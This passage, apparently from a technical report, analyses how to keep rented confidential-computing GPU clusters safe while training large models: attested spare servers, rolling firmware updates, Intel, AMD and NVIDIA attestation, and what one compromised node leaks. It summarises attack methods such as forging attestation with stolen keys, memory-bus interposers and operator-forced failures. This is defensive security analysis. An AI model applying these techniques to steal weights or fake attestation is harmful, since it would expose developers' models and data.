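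On a Grace Blackwell rack, technicians replace a tray instead of a server. The new tray has to rejoin the group that shares GPU memory. In the sample log in NVIDIA's rack guide, the trays took about a minute to confirm that their configurations matched. If the service that manages this sharing isn't running on one tray, it never becomes ready on the others. Rebooting a whole rack requires at least seven minutes of prescribed waiting before the compute trays can power on.

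Replacing a tray can also leave old identifiers behind. NVIDIA's driver release notes, *Version 595.58.03(Linux)/595.97(Windows)*, list a fix that removes the old GPUs' identifiers from default partitions after a tray replacement. Earlier versions presumably added the new identifiers and kept the old ones. Owners with an earlier driver should check that the default partitions no longer include the removed tray's GPUs.

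### Cold, booted and pre-attested spares

Meta's measurements show why operators keep spares ready. When its system returned all the GPUs to the company's internal cloud and asked for a new set, this step alone took up to five minutes. Reserving a few standby machines made it much shorter. In a confidential cluster, the owner also has to decide how much of the admission procedure a spare should complete in advance:

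| Spare | Work left when a server fails | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cold (powered off) | Boot, attest, admit, rekey, load | A fault that appears only at boot |
| Booted, not attested | Attest, admit, rekey, load | The spare may fail attestation |
| Attested, without keys | Repeat the attestation, admit, rekey, load | The first verdict is out of date |
| Attested, with keys | Rekey, load | One more machine from which a thief can take the keys |

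NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that firmware release 1.6.0 for Hopper servers could make a GPU disappear from the PCIe bus during boot in Protected PCIe mode. With a cold spare, the owner would discover the missing GPU while the whole run was waiting.

Attesting a spare in advance catches lasting problems, such as a missing reference file or the wrong driver, while there is time to fix them. As with a working server, a revocation or a newly published flaw can later invalidate the verdict without any change to the spare. A spare is also easier to tamper with unnoticed than a working server, because no job stalls when someone resets its GPUs. The verifier should therefore check spares as often as working servers, and once more just before admission. That last check takes seconds if the reference files and certificate status are already cached.

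Giving spares the keys in advance saves almost no time, because removing the failed server means everyone needs a new group key and the spare's old copy is useless for the restart. Sharing the keys early also lets an idle machine decrypt the cluster's traffic for weeks. The spare can instead keep an encrypted copy of the latest checkpoint on its disk, which saves download time without exposing the model.

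The owner needs only a few attested spares at any moment. If failures come every 3.1 hours and preparing another spare takes five minutes, a second failure arrives during those five minutes about 3% of the time, or about 11 times in 419 failures. With two ready spares, the chance of running out falls to about 0.04% per failure. A third would reduce the risk further at little cost, but a few spares won't be enough if a power fault takes out a whole row of servers.

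The total pool has to be larger because repairs take time. At IBM's rates, if a repair takes two weeks, an average of 19 to 48 of the example cluster's servers would be out for repair. Lablup's cluster had three spares for 60 training servers, or 5%. The same ratio would mean 102 spares here.

### What attested recovery costs

Suppose attestation adds five minutes to each of Meta's 419 unexpected interruptions, which is about what booting a cold spare would take. The total is

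419 × 5 minutes = 2,095 minutes ≈ 35 hours

or 2.7% of the 54 days. For 16,384 GPUs that is about 572,000 GPU-hours, or $1.1 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Meta reported more than 90% effective training time, so it lost less than 130 hours to all causes. Thirty-five more would have increased its losses by at least a quarter.

The estimate is fairly pessimistic because it assumes that every interruption requires a new VM. At the rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, the same five minutes each would add up to about 21 lost hours, or 1.6%. A booted spare reduces the lost time further. If attestation and rekeying add 90 seconds, 419 interruptions take up 10.5 hours, or 0.8%. A rented spare costs the owner about the same whether it is on or off, so there is little reason to leave the next few spares in line powered off.

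The delay matters more in larger clusters. At 100,000 GPUs, Meta's ordinary recovery already takes up to 10 of the 18 minutes between failures, leaving as little as 44% of the time for training. Five more minutes would reduce that to 17%.

Meta's *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* describes a system in which only the group of GPUs that contains the failed server restarts, and the other groups keep training. This reduced the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raised effective training time to 80%. The spare could boot and attest while the other groups train, so attestation would delay the run much less. But the restarted group copies the latest model state directly from GPUs in the other groups, so the broker would have to admit the spare before the copying starts. The other groups would also have to change keys without stopping, and no published system seems to do both.

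### Machines that come back from repair

Operators like to reuse failed machines quickly. *Leto*'s experiments use one warm spare, and the server it replaces becomes the next spare. This is reasonable when failures are planned, but in a real cluster it would make a machine that failed for unknown reasons the next to receive the keys.

A few machines also cause a large share of the problems. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions, and Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers. An owner might reasonably remove a server from the run after two or three unexplained failures, even if it passes attestation each time.

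A repaired server may come back with different parts. The verdict on each GPU includes a unique identifier, which NVIDIA calls the *ueid*, so a replacement GPU fails the device-list check even if it is genuine. The check should fail, because somebody should confirm the change against the repair record before adding the new identifier. The newest version of NVIDIA's claims has an optional field for the interfaces between each GPU and the NVSwitches. If a verifier returns this field, the owner can compare it with the value from before the repair to see whether someone has moved the GPU to another board.

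When operators add a replacement part to the device list, they also have to remove the old one. A GPU that has gone to a repair center still has a valid certificate, and anyone who gets it working can use it to answer the verifier's challenges. Parts that produce no attestation evidence, such as cables and most of the motherboard, need a physical inspection or at least a trustworthy repair record.

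Repaired GPU memory is probably the most common special case, as memory caused 22.9% of interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, more than any other cause. On Hopper, the repair described earlier makes a healthy GPU fail attestation with older drivers. NVIDIA lists five affected driver versions in an advisory, which it suggests showing to the security team to explain the failure. The advisory describes no effect on the GPU's certificate, so a repaired GPU whose certificate is revoked or "on hold" has some other problem.

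The difference between a certificate hold and a measurement mismatch matters because the PPCIE Verifier can be set to accept certificates that are on hold. NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* lists this option, and a technician struggling to get a repaired server running might be tempted to turn it on. That wouldn't fix a measurement mismatch, and it would weaken the check for all eight GPUs.

An attacker could also use the advisory to explain away a real mismatch. The simplest test is to update the driver. If the GPU still fails, the repair didn't cause the mismatch, and the owner should replace the system, as NVIDIA advises for any persistent mismatch.

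On Blackwell GPUs, by contrast, NVIDIA's *RMA Policy* says that the third attempt to work around an uncorrectable error in the same memory bank triggers a repair that uses a spare channel, if there is one. The GPU is then ready for use. This repair might not require removing the server from its rack. An owner should ask NVIDIA whether the repair changes the measurements, because if it does, a healthy server could fail its next check.

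### Failures that an operator causes

The operator of a rented cluster can make any server fail by cutting its power. If the operator also chooses the replacement, it can bring in a machine that it has prepared. That machine might have a probe on its memory bus, or its owner might already have extracted an attestation key, and it would pass attestation in either case.

Forcing a failure only helps an operator that couldn't include the bad server at the start. If someone chose all 2,048 servers and nobody inspected them, the operator could have included the bad one from the first day. The attack is more useful when the developer inspected the original servers, or when the operator obtains its tools or comes under government pressure halfway through the run.

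A single forced failure is almost impossible to spot among hundreds of real ones. If failures occur independently, the count in a period with 419 expected failures will typically vary by about 20 in either direction, so an operator could add one a week without standing out. A forced failure also has many possible innocent explanations. Meta attributed 42 of the interruptions on its 32,000-GPU job to host maintenance and 38 to system reboots, together about 12%. *TrainMover* notes that operators of shared clusters often reassign servers to reduce network congestion. Lablup adds that operators may exclude a server as a precaution, so an exclusion doesn't always mean that the hardware is faulty.

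Several policies limit what the operator gains:

- **A closed pool.** The developer inspects the spares before the run and adds them to the device list with the original servers. The broker refuses any other machine unless two people at the developer approve it.
- **A random choice.** The developer's scheduler picks the spare after the failure. With one bad machine among 100 spares, a forced failure then has a 1% chance of bringing it in.
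- **The same server first.** If a server fails without a hardware error and passes attestation after a reboot, it returns to the run, so cutting its power briefly doesn't bring in a new machine.
- **A limit on removals.** If servers or spares drop out unusually fast, the broker stops admitting replacements until someone has looked into it.

Choosing spares at random gives less protection than it seems to. Ordinary hardware failures might use 41 to 102 spares a month, so a bad machine in a pool of 100 would probably join the run within two or three months even if the operator did nothing. The operator could also unplug the other 99, leaving only the bad one to choose. Random selection mostly takes away the operator's control over when a bad machine joins, so inspecting the pool and limiting removals matter more.

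The hardest case is when the spare pool is empty and the operator offers a machine from another building. The machine will probably pass attestation, and every hour of waiting costs about $33,000 in idle GPUs. If the training software can drop a group of GPUs and continue with the others, as Meta's does, the developer can keep training at reduced speed while it inspects the machine. Otherwise, the developer should decide before the run how long it is willing to wait, since a hostile operator could time its offer for this moment.

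## Updating firmware across the cluster during a run

A firmware update requires new reference values in the verifier's policy, whereas a replacement server normally runs the same firmware as the server it replaces. Meta interrupted its Llama 3 run for planned firmware upgrades, so a training run probably won't finish on the firmware versions it started with.

Suppose the policy allows only one hash for each piece of firmware, and 64 of the example cluster's 2,048 servers have the new version. The old hash list would reject those 64, and a new list would reject the other 1,984. With hourly re-checks, either list would halt the run within an hour. The policy therefore has to accept two versions temporarily, a situation engineers call *version skew*.

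Simply adding the new hash for each component makes the policy too loose. If an update changes five components, accepting the old and new versions of each allows 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Most are untested, and some don't work. According to NVIDIA's *Version 580.95.05(Linux)/581.42(Windows)*, that driver won't start on some Hopper GPUs with a VBIOS older than 96.00.68.00, so the VBIOS update has to come first. Each server passes through only six states if all servers install the five components in the same order. The owner can approve those six as complete sets, or only the first and last if servers hold no keys in the other four.

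### A switch tray halfway through an update

The switch tray in NVIDIA's GB200 rack can fail its check during a perfectly normal update, because NVIDIA writes the reference files for a tray that has finished updating. A mismatch can appear in three places:

- The BMC and the FPGA share a reference file, so if the BMC has new firmware and the FPGA still has the old, neither release's file matches both. The owner has to update them together, unless the two releases contain the same FPGA firmware.
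- While one of the two NVSwitch chips is ahead of the other, one of them fails against either release's file.
- The tray can store a component's firmware in two flash chips, and the file gives the same value for both copies. Until the update reaches the second copy, that copy fails, even if the tray already runs the new version.

The last mismatch is a useful warning because devices often keep a second copy of their firmware to boot from if the first is damaged, and booting from that copy would bring back the old version.

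An owner can withhold a passing verdict from the tray until every component and both flash copies match one release. This is simpler than writing exceptions for all three cases, which could let an attacker leave a tray half-updated indefinitely. The rack's 72 GPUs hold no keys until the tray passes.

### Intel's TCB levels

CPU vendors rely less on exact hashes. They give each component a *security version number*, which can go up when a release fixes a security flaw. A verifier can require a minimum number, so later versions pass without a policy change.

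Intel calls a full set of these numbers a *TCB level*. (The TCB, or trusted computing base, is all the hardware, firmware and software that the protection depends on.) A server with the numbers s₁ … sₙ meets a level r₁ … rₙ if

sᵢ ≥ rᵢ for every component i

When a flaw calls for a new level, Intel starts a *TCB recovery*. It publishes signed reference data for the new level, and operators install the fix. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* gives two dates for each event, because the reference data comes in an early and a standard edition:

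| Recovery event | Early edition | Standard edition |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | May 13, 2025 | May 13, 2026 |
| 20 | August 12, 2025 | August 12, 2026 |
| 21 | February 10, 2026 | February 10, 2027 |

A verifier that doesn't specify an edition gets the standard one. As of October 2026, that verifier doesn't require the February fixes, and it won't until February 2027. Intel describes the delay as a grace period, since marking servers "out of date" immediately could cut off a large share of a service's users. A training cluster has one owner and usually one operator, so it doesn't need a year's delay and its verifier should use the early edition.

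The early edition changes whenever Intel starts another recovery, which could happen during a run. Scott_R_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, explains in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes* that a verifier can now request the data for a specific event by number, so an owner can stay on event 21 until the cluster is ready for the next one.

Reference data can also be wrong. Scott_R_Intel reports in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* that after event 19, the early edition of the data required a BIOS update on some servers that should have needed only a runtime update. An owner should test new reference data on a few patched servers before enforcing it.

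Whether an Intel update interrupts the run depends on the flaw it fixes. The February fixes replace the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates confidential VMs. If the hypervisor supports it, the host can replace the module while VMs run. Otherwise, the server needs a restart. Event 20 included a flaw that required a new BIOS on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors.

### AMD's versioned keys

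AMD's *TCB version* combines the microcode patch level with the security version numbers of the SEV-SNP firmware, the security processor's operating system and its boot loader. The *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) defines the patch level as the lowest on any core, so one unpatched core lowers it for the whole chip.

AMD also builds the version into the key that signs attestation reports. The firmware derives this key from secrets unique to the chip and from a TCB version. It can compute the key for its current version or any earlier one, but not for a later one. A chain of hashes has this property:

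Kᵥ₋₁ = H(Kᵥ)

Firmware that has Kᵥ₋₁ can't reverse the hash to find Kᵥ, so an unpatched server can't sign a report as a patched one. Every CPU also has a new signing key after an update, so the verifier will need at least 2,048 new certificates for the example cluster. The owner should download them before updating the first server.

The hypervisor can load new SEV-SNP firmware while confidential VMs are running, unless the installed version is too old. The new firmware is *provisional* at first. In AMD's example, a server that booted version 1.51.1 loads 1.51.21, and the hypervisor can then commit to the new version or go back to the old one. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, committing prevents a return to the earlier firmware.

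The operator controls the hypervisor, so a hostile operator could load the fix, pass a check of the running version, and then return to the vulnerable firmware. A verifier can prevent this by requiring a signature from the new version's key, because provisional firmware never signs with a key newer than the committed version's. Such a signature shows that the operator has committed the update. IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft format for AMD reference values, has fields for both the installed and the committed firmware versions.

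The hypervisor can also make a patched server report an older version, which gives customers time to fetch the new certificates. This does not weaken security, but the server will fail a strict check until the operator changes the setting.

### NVIDIA's manifests and minimum versions

The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference manifests for whichever driver and VBIOS versions a GPU reports, so GPUs on the old and new versions both pass automatically during an update. A GPU that nobody has updated for a year also passes, provided NVIDIA hasn't revoked its manifests. To reject outdated GPUs, the owner has to set minimum versions in its own policy.

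NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list the minimum versions for Protected PCIe as HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0 (which contains VBIOS 96.00.D9.00), PPCIE Verifier 1.5.0 and driver 580.65.06. These versions may still have known flaws. The minimums can also change quickly. For example, NVIDIA revised one of the Blackwell entries within the same month.

NVIDIA's revocation service has covered driver and VBIOS manifests since July 2023 and NVSwitch manifests since August 2024. The owner should move the cluster off an old version before NVIDIA revokes that version.

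| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | NVIDIA GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the evidence shows the version | Security version numbers | Security version numbers, also built into the signing key | Exact hashes |
| What happens to newer versions | They pass | They pass once the verifier has the new certificates | They pass once NVIDIA publishes the manifests |
| What rules out an old version | The recovery event that the verifier uses | A minimum in the owner's policy | A minimum in the owner's policy, or a revoked manifest |

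The confidential VM's own image still needs an exact hash. In NVIDIA's design for confidential containers, the GPU driver is inside the VM, not on the host, so updating the driver requires a new image. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, the design also gained support between releases 1.0.0 and 1.1.0 for newer versions of Kata Containers (which runs containers inside VMs), the container runtime and the host operating system.

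### An update in 32 batches

A rolling update, in which the servers change a batch at a time, could go like this:

1. The owner downloads the new reference files, checks their signatures, tests the new versions on a spare, and publishes a policy with the old set, the new set and an end date for the old one.
2. The verifier accepts both sets until that date.
3. The broker removes a batch of 64 servers from the membership and changes the cluster's keys. The operator shuts down the batch's VMs, installs the update and restarts the servers.
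4. Each server goes through the full admission procedure again, with a new key pair.
5. After the last batch, the verifier stops accepting the old set.
6. The operator commits the new firmware and raises any other rollback limits that the hardware offers.

Under step 2, an operator could move an updated server back to the old version and it would still pass. To prevent this, the verifier can keep a minimum version mᵢ for each server i, accept a report of version v only if v ≥ mᵢ, and then set mᵢ = v. A server can then return to an older version only if the owner deliberately resets its minimum.

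If each batch takes 30 minutes, including the restart and attestation, 32 batches in a row take 16 hours. The whole cluster would be idle throughout, because a synchronous run can't continue without the missing servers.

Using spare servers avoids most of the downtime. The operator first updates 64 spares and swaps them in right after a checkpoint. It then updates the 64 servers they replaced, which become the next spares. If changing keys, loading state and reconnecting stalls the run for three minutes per swap, 32 swaps stall it for 96 minutes.

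Stopping the run and updating every server at once is the cheapest option but also the riskiest, since a faulty release could disable the entire cluster. The owner can reduce the risk by first swapping in 64 updated spares and training with them for a day, then updating everything else in one planned stop.

| Plan | Run stalled | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | When the last unpatched server loses the keys |
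|---|---|---|---|
| 32 batches, no spares | 16 hours | $524,000 | After about 16 hours |
| 32 batches, 64 spares | 96 minutes | $52,000 | After about 17 hours |
| All at once | 30 minutes | $16,000 | Within minutes |
| 64 spares first, the rest a day later | 33 minutes | $18,000 | After about a day |

The last column matters most when the update fixes a security flaw. Each swap gives the cluster new keys, but the unpatched servers receive them too. After 31 of the 32 swaps, 64 unpatched servers still hold the current keys, and an attacker can steal them by compromising any one of those servers. A rolling update therefore gives little protection until it ends, while a single stop protects the cluster immediately.

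If all the fixes can be installed while VMs are running, as some of Intel's and AMD's can, none of these plans is necessary. The servers could update within the hour and attest again without leaving the run.

Servers that are out for repair during the update will come back with the old firmware. The operator has to update them before they request admission, and can do so because installing firmware doesn't require the cluster's keys.

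The owner must judge when to take the last step, because blocking rollback stops an attacker from reinstalling the vulnerable version but also stops the owner from going back if the new one is faulty. For example, NVIDIA doesn't support returning from HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier. With AMD's firmware, the owner could have the operator leave the first batch provisional during the trial day. Those servers would still sign with the old version's key, which the policy accepts until the end date.

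### Pinning the versions or patching a flaw

Some owners would rather *pin* the versions, keeping the same firmware and software for the whole run. Updates can cause problems. NVIDIA warned in its August 2025 notes that version 2.26.2 of NCCL could slow applications by up to 10% in Protected PCIe mode. On a 54-day run, an unnoticed 10% slowdown would waste about five days, or $4.2 million for 16,384 GPUs. Owners also don't need to install every update. NVIDIA released drivers in the same series on March 24, April 28 and August 3, 2026, and an owner without a specific reason to update could reasonably have skipped all three.

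Security flaws are a good reason to update. On August 11, 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed three flaws in the TDX module in advisory INTEL-SA-01436 and rated the most severe 7.0 out of 10. An attacker with privileged access to the system software could use that flaw to gain more privileges and expose data, although Intel considers the attack complex. The advisory covers module versions up to 1.5.28 on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and up to 2.0.16 on some Xeon 6 processors. In its February recovery event, Intel had asked for 1.5.24 and 2.0.14. A cluster that updated to those versions and then pinned them was therefore running modules with known flaws by August.

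A hostile cloud operator has exactly the kind of access that this attack requires, so a developer renting a cluster should patch. (What an unpatched server could actually leak is a separate question.) A rough test is to patch when

q · L > C

where q is the chance that someone uses the flaw to steal the weights before the run ends, L is the loss from the theft, and C is the cost of updating. If the planned stop and an allowance for things going wrong cost $100,000, and the weights are worth $100 million, patching pays once q exceeds 0.1%. Nobody can estimate q precisely, but a high-severity flaw that the operator can reach probably clears that bar.

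The answer is less clear when the owner trusts the people who run the machines. Flashbots, which operates infrastructure for the Ethereum blockchain, responded to four other TDX advisories in its *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026). Two concerned software that Flashbots doesn't use, and it had fixed the other two on its affected systems before the public disclosure. The flaws didn't affect BuilderNet, one of its services, because no untrusted person has privileged access there, but Flashbots planned to patch those hosts soon anyway.

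A patch can also arrive before the verifier can require it. On the same day in August, Intel (2026) released microcode for a medium-severity flaw in Xeon 6 processors and said only that a TCB recovery was "planned". Until the recovery happens, a verifier using Intel's reference data probably can't distinguish patched servers from unpatched ones, so the customer has to trust the operator's claim that the patch is installed.

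The most practical policy is to pin all firmware versions at the start of the run and make exceptions only for serious flaws that the expected attacker could exploit. Less urgent fixes can wait for a planned stop. Before the run begins, the owner should set a deadline for urgent patches, perhaps seven days, after which the verifier rejects the old version. Without a deadline, a hostile operator can keep the cluster vulnerable by delaying patches.

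### Who approves a new version

NVIDIA's configuration template for confidential containers assigns responsibility for each layer. The server's manufacturer or integrator is responsible for the BIOS and management firmware. NVIDIA and the platform operator share responsibility for the GPU software, and the operator and the container software supplier share it for the VM image. A separate "key-release authority" shares responsibility for the key broker. The template also requires the owner to register the VM image's hash as a reference value before the broker releases production keys.

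In a rented cluster, the platform operator may be the attacker, so its approval isn't enough. Two people at the developer should approve every new reference value, as they do for other policy changes. A vendor's signature doesn't replace their approval, because the vendor also signed the vulnerable version. The approvers can read the release notes, compare the published values with those a trusted spare reports, and have someone independently rebuild the VM image to check that the hash matches.

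Recording approvals in a public, append-only log would make it hard for an insider to add a doctored build unnoticed. The log doesn't have to reveal the cluster's configuration. For each policy, the owner can publish

c = H(r ‖ policy)

where r is a random number. Without r, outsiders could hash likely combinations of public firmware versions until one matched. The owner gives r and the policy to an auditor, or publishes them once the versions are out of use. The key broker refuses any policy whose value c isn't in the log.

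Parts of this already exist. Apple publishes its server software releases in such a log. Automata checks Intel's signature and then stores Intel's recovery event numbers on a public blockchain, so anyone can look up which events Intel currently supports. But that record doesn't show which event a particular customer requires, and no AI developer seems to log its approvals publicly.

A log only helps if somebody reads it in time. The broker could wait 24 hours before accepting a newly logged version, so that a second team can object, but apply withdrawals immediately. For an urgent patch, the delay leaves the flaw open longer, so the owner might let a third approver waive the delay.

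## What one compromised or outdated node exposes

During a rolling update, unpatched servers hold the same keys as patched ones. If an attacker breaks into an unpatched server, the loss depends on how much of the model the training software placed there and on what else the server's keys can decrypt. The examples below assume that the attacker can read everything in the confidential VM and its eight GPUs. This is realistic because, as Gu and colleagues point out, the VM holds the code and data before they reach a GPU and has full rights to configure the GPU.

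### How much of the model one server holds

In plain data parallelism, every GPU has a complete copy of the model and works on different data. A model with 4 billion parameters takes up 8 GB at two bytes per parameter, and a compromised server with eight GPUs holds eight copies of it.

Larger models don't fit on one GPU, so developers also split the model. Suppose the example cluster trains a model with 405 billion parameters (810 GB) in 128 copies, each spread over 16 servers.

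*Pipeline parallelism* gives each server a block of consecutive layers, called a stage. With 16 stages, one server holds about 25 billion parameters, or 51 GB. It receives intermediate results from the stage before it and gradients from the stage after it. A server in the first stage also reads about 1/128 of the training text.

*Tensor parallelism* cuts the matrices in each layer into slices. Developers usually keep the slices inside one server, where NVLink is fast, and a bad server then has all of them. If the slices were spread over 16 servers, a bad server would hold 51 GB again, but this time a sixteenth of every layer. In the common design, the servers add up their partial results after each layer and all of them get the total. The attacker therefore knows what went into the layer and what came out, and can subtract its own server's contribution:

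y_others = y_total − y_own

In principle, an attacker with enough of these results could train a substitute for the missing slices. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on a large model.

*Expert parallelism* suits models whose layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token (a word or part of one) to a few of them. Take a model with a trillion parameters, 95% of them in experts spread over 32 servers. If each server also has its own copy of the other 5%, it holds

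0.05 + 0.95 / 32 ≈ 8%

of the model, or about 160 GB.

| Split | Weights on one bad server | What else the server sees |
|---|---|---|
| Data only, 4 billion parameters | All 8 GB | The averaged gradient for the whole model |
| Pipeline, 405 billion, 16 servers | 51 of 810 GB | Results from the neighboring stages |
| Tensor, 405 billion, 16 servers | 51 of 810 GB | Inputs and outputs of every layer |
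| Expert, 1 trillion, 32 servers | 160 GB of 2 TB | Intermediate results for the tokens sent to its experts |

These shares cover only the weights. Every server also runs the training program, so one compromised server usually leaks all the code and settings, however the developer splits the model.

A patient thief may not need 16 bad servers to collect 16 stages. If the scheduler assigned stages at random after every restart, one server would have held all of them after an average of

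16 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/16) ≈ 54

assignments, which takes about a week at one failure every 3.1 hours. The pieces would come from different days, but near the end of a run, when the weights change slowly, the combination might still work fairly well. The scheduler can prevent this by keeping each server on the same stage and giving a spare the stage of the server it replaces.

### What passes through a server

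*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces a ring all-reduce between protected GPUs. Each GPU cuts its gradient into chunks. It decrypts the chunk it receives from its neighbor, adds its own values, encrypts the sum and passes it on. The completed sums then go around the ring, encrypted the same way, until every GPU has all of them. The encryption protects the data from someone tapping the cable, but not from the GPUs in the ring.

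If a ring connects the 128 GPUs that hold the same part of the model, a compromised GPU receives 1/128 of its neighbor's gradient at the first hop in each training step, before other GPUs' gradients are added. Researchers have reconstructed training examples from the gradients of small batches, but such a small piece of a large batch's gradient probably reveals little.

The totals are more valuable because a thief with an old checkpoint and every averaged gradient since then can apply the same updates and arrive at the current weights. In the pipeline example, one server sees only the totals for its own stage, unless its keys can decrypt other servers' traffic.

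### How the keys change the loss

With a single cluster-wide key, the bad server can decrypt traffic between all 2,096,128 pairs of servers, while pairwise keys limit it to its own links, at most 2,047 pairs, or about 0.1%. The attacker also has to capture the other servers' traffic, which is easy for a hostile operator who runs the switches. That traffic may include weights, since Meta's fault-tolerant system copies the model's state from healthy GPUs to a group that restarts.

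Speed isn't a reason to prefer the shared key. Encryption slows training because each message must be encrypted and authenticated, and that takes the same work whether two servers share the key or 2,048 do. Lee and colleagues found that encrypted training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long per step on average. Sending gradients in larger batches reduced the slowdown for GPT-2-XL, the largest model they discuss, from 41.6 times to 3.03 times. Asad and Grunseid measured a 10 to 13% loss on newer GPUs, which suggests that the hardware matters a great deal.

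The same reasoning applies to stored data. If one key encrypts the whole 4.9 TB checkpoint, a compromised server that can reach the storage can read the complete model. Using a separate key for each stage limits the exposure to about 300 GB.

The exposure also depends on how often the keys change. If two servers agree on fresh keys every few hours and erase the old ones, an attacker who breaks in on day 30 can't read traffic recorded on day 1. With a group key that never changes, the attacker can decrypt all the traffic recorded under it.

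All validators on Secret Network, a blockchain that processes private data inside Intel enclaves, share one master key. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted one node's private key and used it to obtain the master key, which broke the confidentiality of the entire network.

### The physical attacks of 2025

That result came from one of three attacks that researchers published in the autumn of 2025. All three defeat the memory encryption of server CPUs and require physical access to the machine. (SGX is Intel's older technology for protecting single programs in enclaves.)

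| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 30 | September 30 | October 28 |
| Platforms | Intel SGX, third-generation Xeon | Intel SGX, third-generation Xeon; AMD SEV | Intel SGX and TDX, fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 |
| What the researchers obtained | The key that signs SGX attestations | Access to protected memory | Intel attestation keys from a fully patched machine; signing keys from inside an AMD confidential VM |
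| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |

The costs come from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, KU Leuven (which developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham), and Chuang and colleagues. Earlier research had priced comparable equipment at around $170,000, which made these attacks seem within reach only of intelligence agencies.

An attacker doesn't need physical access for long. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post whose author works at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the time needed at under 45 minutes for WireTap and about 15 minutes for TEE.fail. (TEEs are trusted execution environments, such as enclaves and confidential VMs.) KU Leuven names data center maintenance staff as possible attackers and says that Battering RAM leaves no trace.

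The vendors replied that their products don't promise to stop physical attacks. Intel said it would not issue a CVE, the usual public identifier for a vulnerability. It recommended an integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, which helps against Battering RAM, but did not offer it as a remedy for WireTap. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position on the newer processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no mitigations. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption, so the affected processors will stay vulnerable as long as they are in use.

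The vendors can fairly say they never promised this protection. But a developer who rents a cluster because attestation "removes the operator from the trust boundary" gets weaker protection than that, at least with these CPUs.

### When the evidence itself is forged

A stolen attestation key does more damage than one stolen VM. During admission, the CPU signs a hash of the nonce, the VM's public key and the device reports. An attacker with the CPU's key can sign such a hash on any computer, with the attacker's public key in place of the VM's. The broker then encrypts the cluster's keys to that public key, and the attacker can decrypt them on a machine without protected memory.

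An attacker can also relay a GPU report from another machine to make an unprotected node look genuine. Chuang and colleagues tested this on dstack, a toolkit for running containers in TDX. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and ran the workload without any protection. According to the forum post, a forged quote with nonsensical measurements still received Intel's highest trust level, "UpToDate".

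The cluster's device list limits this attack. A forged quote carries the identity of the CPU whose key the attacker stole, so a key from a server that isn't on the list fails the check. The broker should also raise an alarm if it receives two simultaneous requests to join with the same CPU identity. Neither rule stops an operator that steals a listed server's key, unplugs that server and connects another machine in its place.

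### An outdated node is not yet a compromised one

An *outdated node* is a genuine machine whose firmware has a known flaw. The owner knows that somebody could break in, but has no evidence that anyone has.

Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked, an attack on AMD servers, gives a malicious host full read and write access to a confidential VM's memory and lets it forge attestation reports. The attack needs no physical access and succeeded every time in the researchers' tests. SecurityWeek reports that RMPocalypse also let attackers fake attestation on three generations of AMD processors, until AMD sent patches to server manufacturers. AMD's versioned signing keys should help even if a report's contents are false, provided the verifier enforces a minimum version.

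As with patching, the urgency depends on who could use the flaw. When a timing attack on TDX became public in October 2025, Flashbots concluded in its *T-time attack analysis* that its products weren't affected, because the attack requires full control of the host and Flashbots trusts its cloud providers.

| What the owner knows | Remove the server | Treat its secrets as stolen | Return to an older checkpoint |
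|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw that the expected attacker can't reach | At the next planned stop | No | No |
| A flaw that the operator could use | By the patch deadline | Plan for it | Only if there are signs of tampering |
| A break-in or a leaked attestation key | Immediately, with the run paused | Yes | Yes |

The physical attacks don't fit this scheme well, since a server with the latest firmware is still vulnerable and no patch is coming. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes one other physical attack as outside AMD's threat model but lists corrected firmware from December 2025, with an indicator bit that presumably lets a verifier require the fix. For TEE.fail, the verifier has no version to require, so the owner has to look at who could have opened the server.

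### Responding to a compromised node

The owner pauses the run, removes the server from the membership, changes the cluster's keys and then investigates. Confidential computing makes the investigation harder because the VM hides its memory from investigators as well as from the operator. Logs are useful only if the server sent them elsewhere before the break-in.

The broker's records then show which keys the server received, and the owner can sort what those keys protected into things it can replace and things it can't:

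- **Replaceable:** storage passwords, node certificates, group and pairwise keys, and any key the server used to sign software.
- **Lost for good:** the weights in its memory, every checkpoint it could both reach and decrypt, the training data it read, and the training code.

Stealing the weights early in a run does less damage than stealing them at the end. A thief who copies them halfway through has an unfinished model, and removing the compromised server keeps the later weights out of reach. The owner therefore has good reason to change keys quickly, even when sure that the thief already has a copy. A shared traffic key weakens this protection, since the thief could decrypt recorded gradients and use them to bring an old checkpoint up to date.

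The owner also has to choose a checkpoint to resume from, and here the concern is tampering rather than theft. The earlier rule, to distrust any checkpoint saved after the server's last successful check, works only if the attacker couldn't forge evidence. If the attestation key leaked, the owner can't rely on the successful checks and has to go back to the earliest time someone could have stolen the key. Suppose the owner discovers the theft on day 40, and the maintenance log shows that a technician opened the server on day 26. Discarding those 14 days of training costs about $11 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The owner may prefer to keep the newer checkpoint and test the model heavily, especially if the motive was clearly theft.

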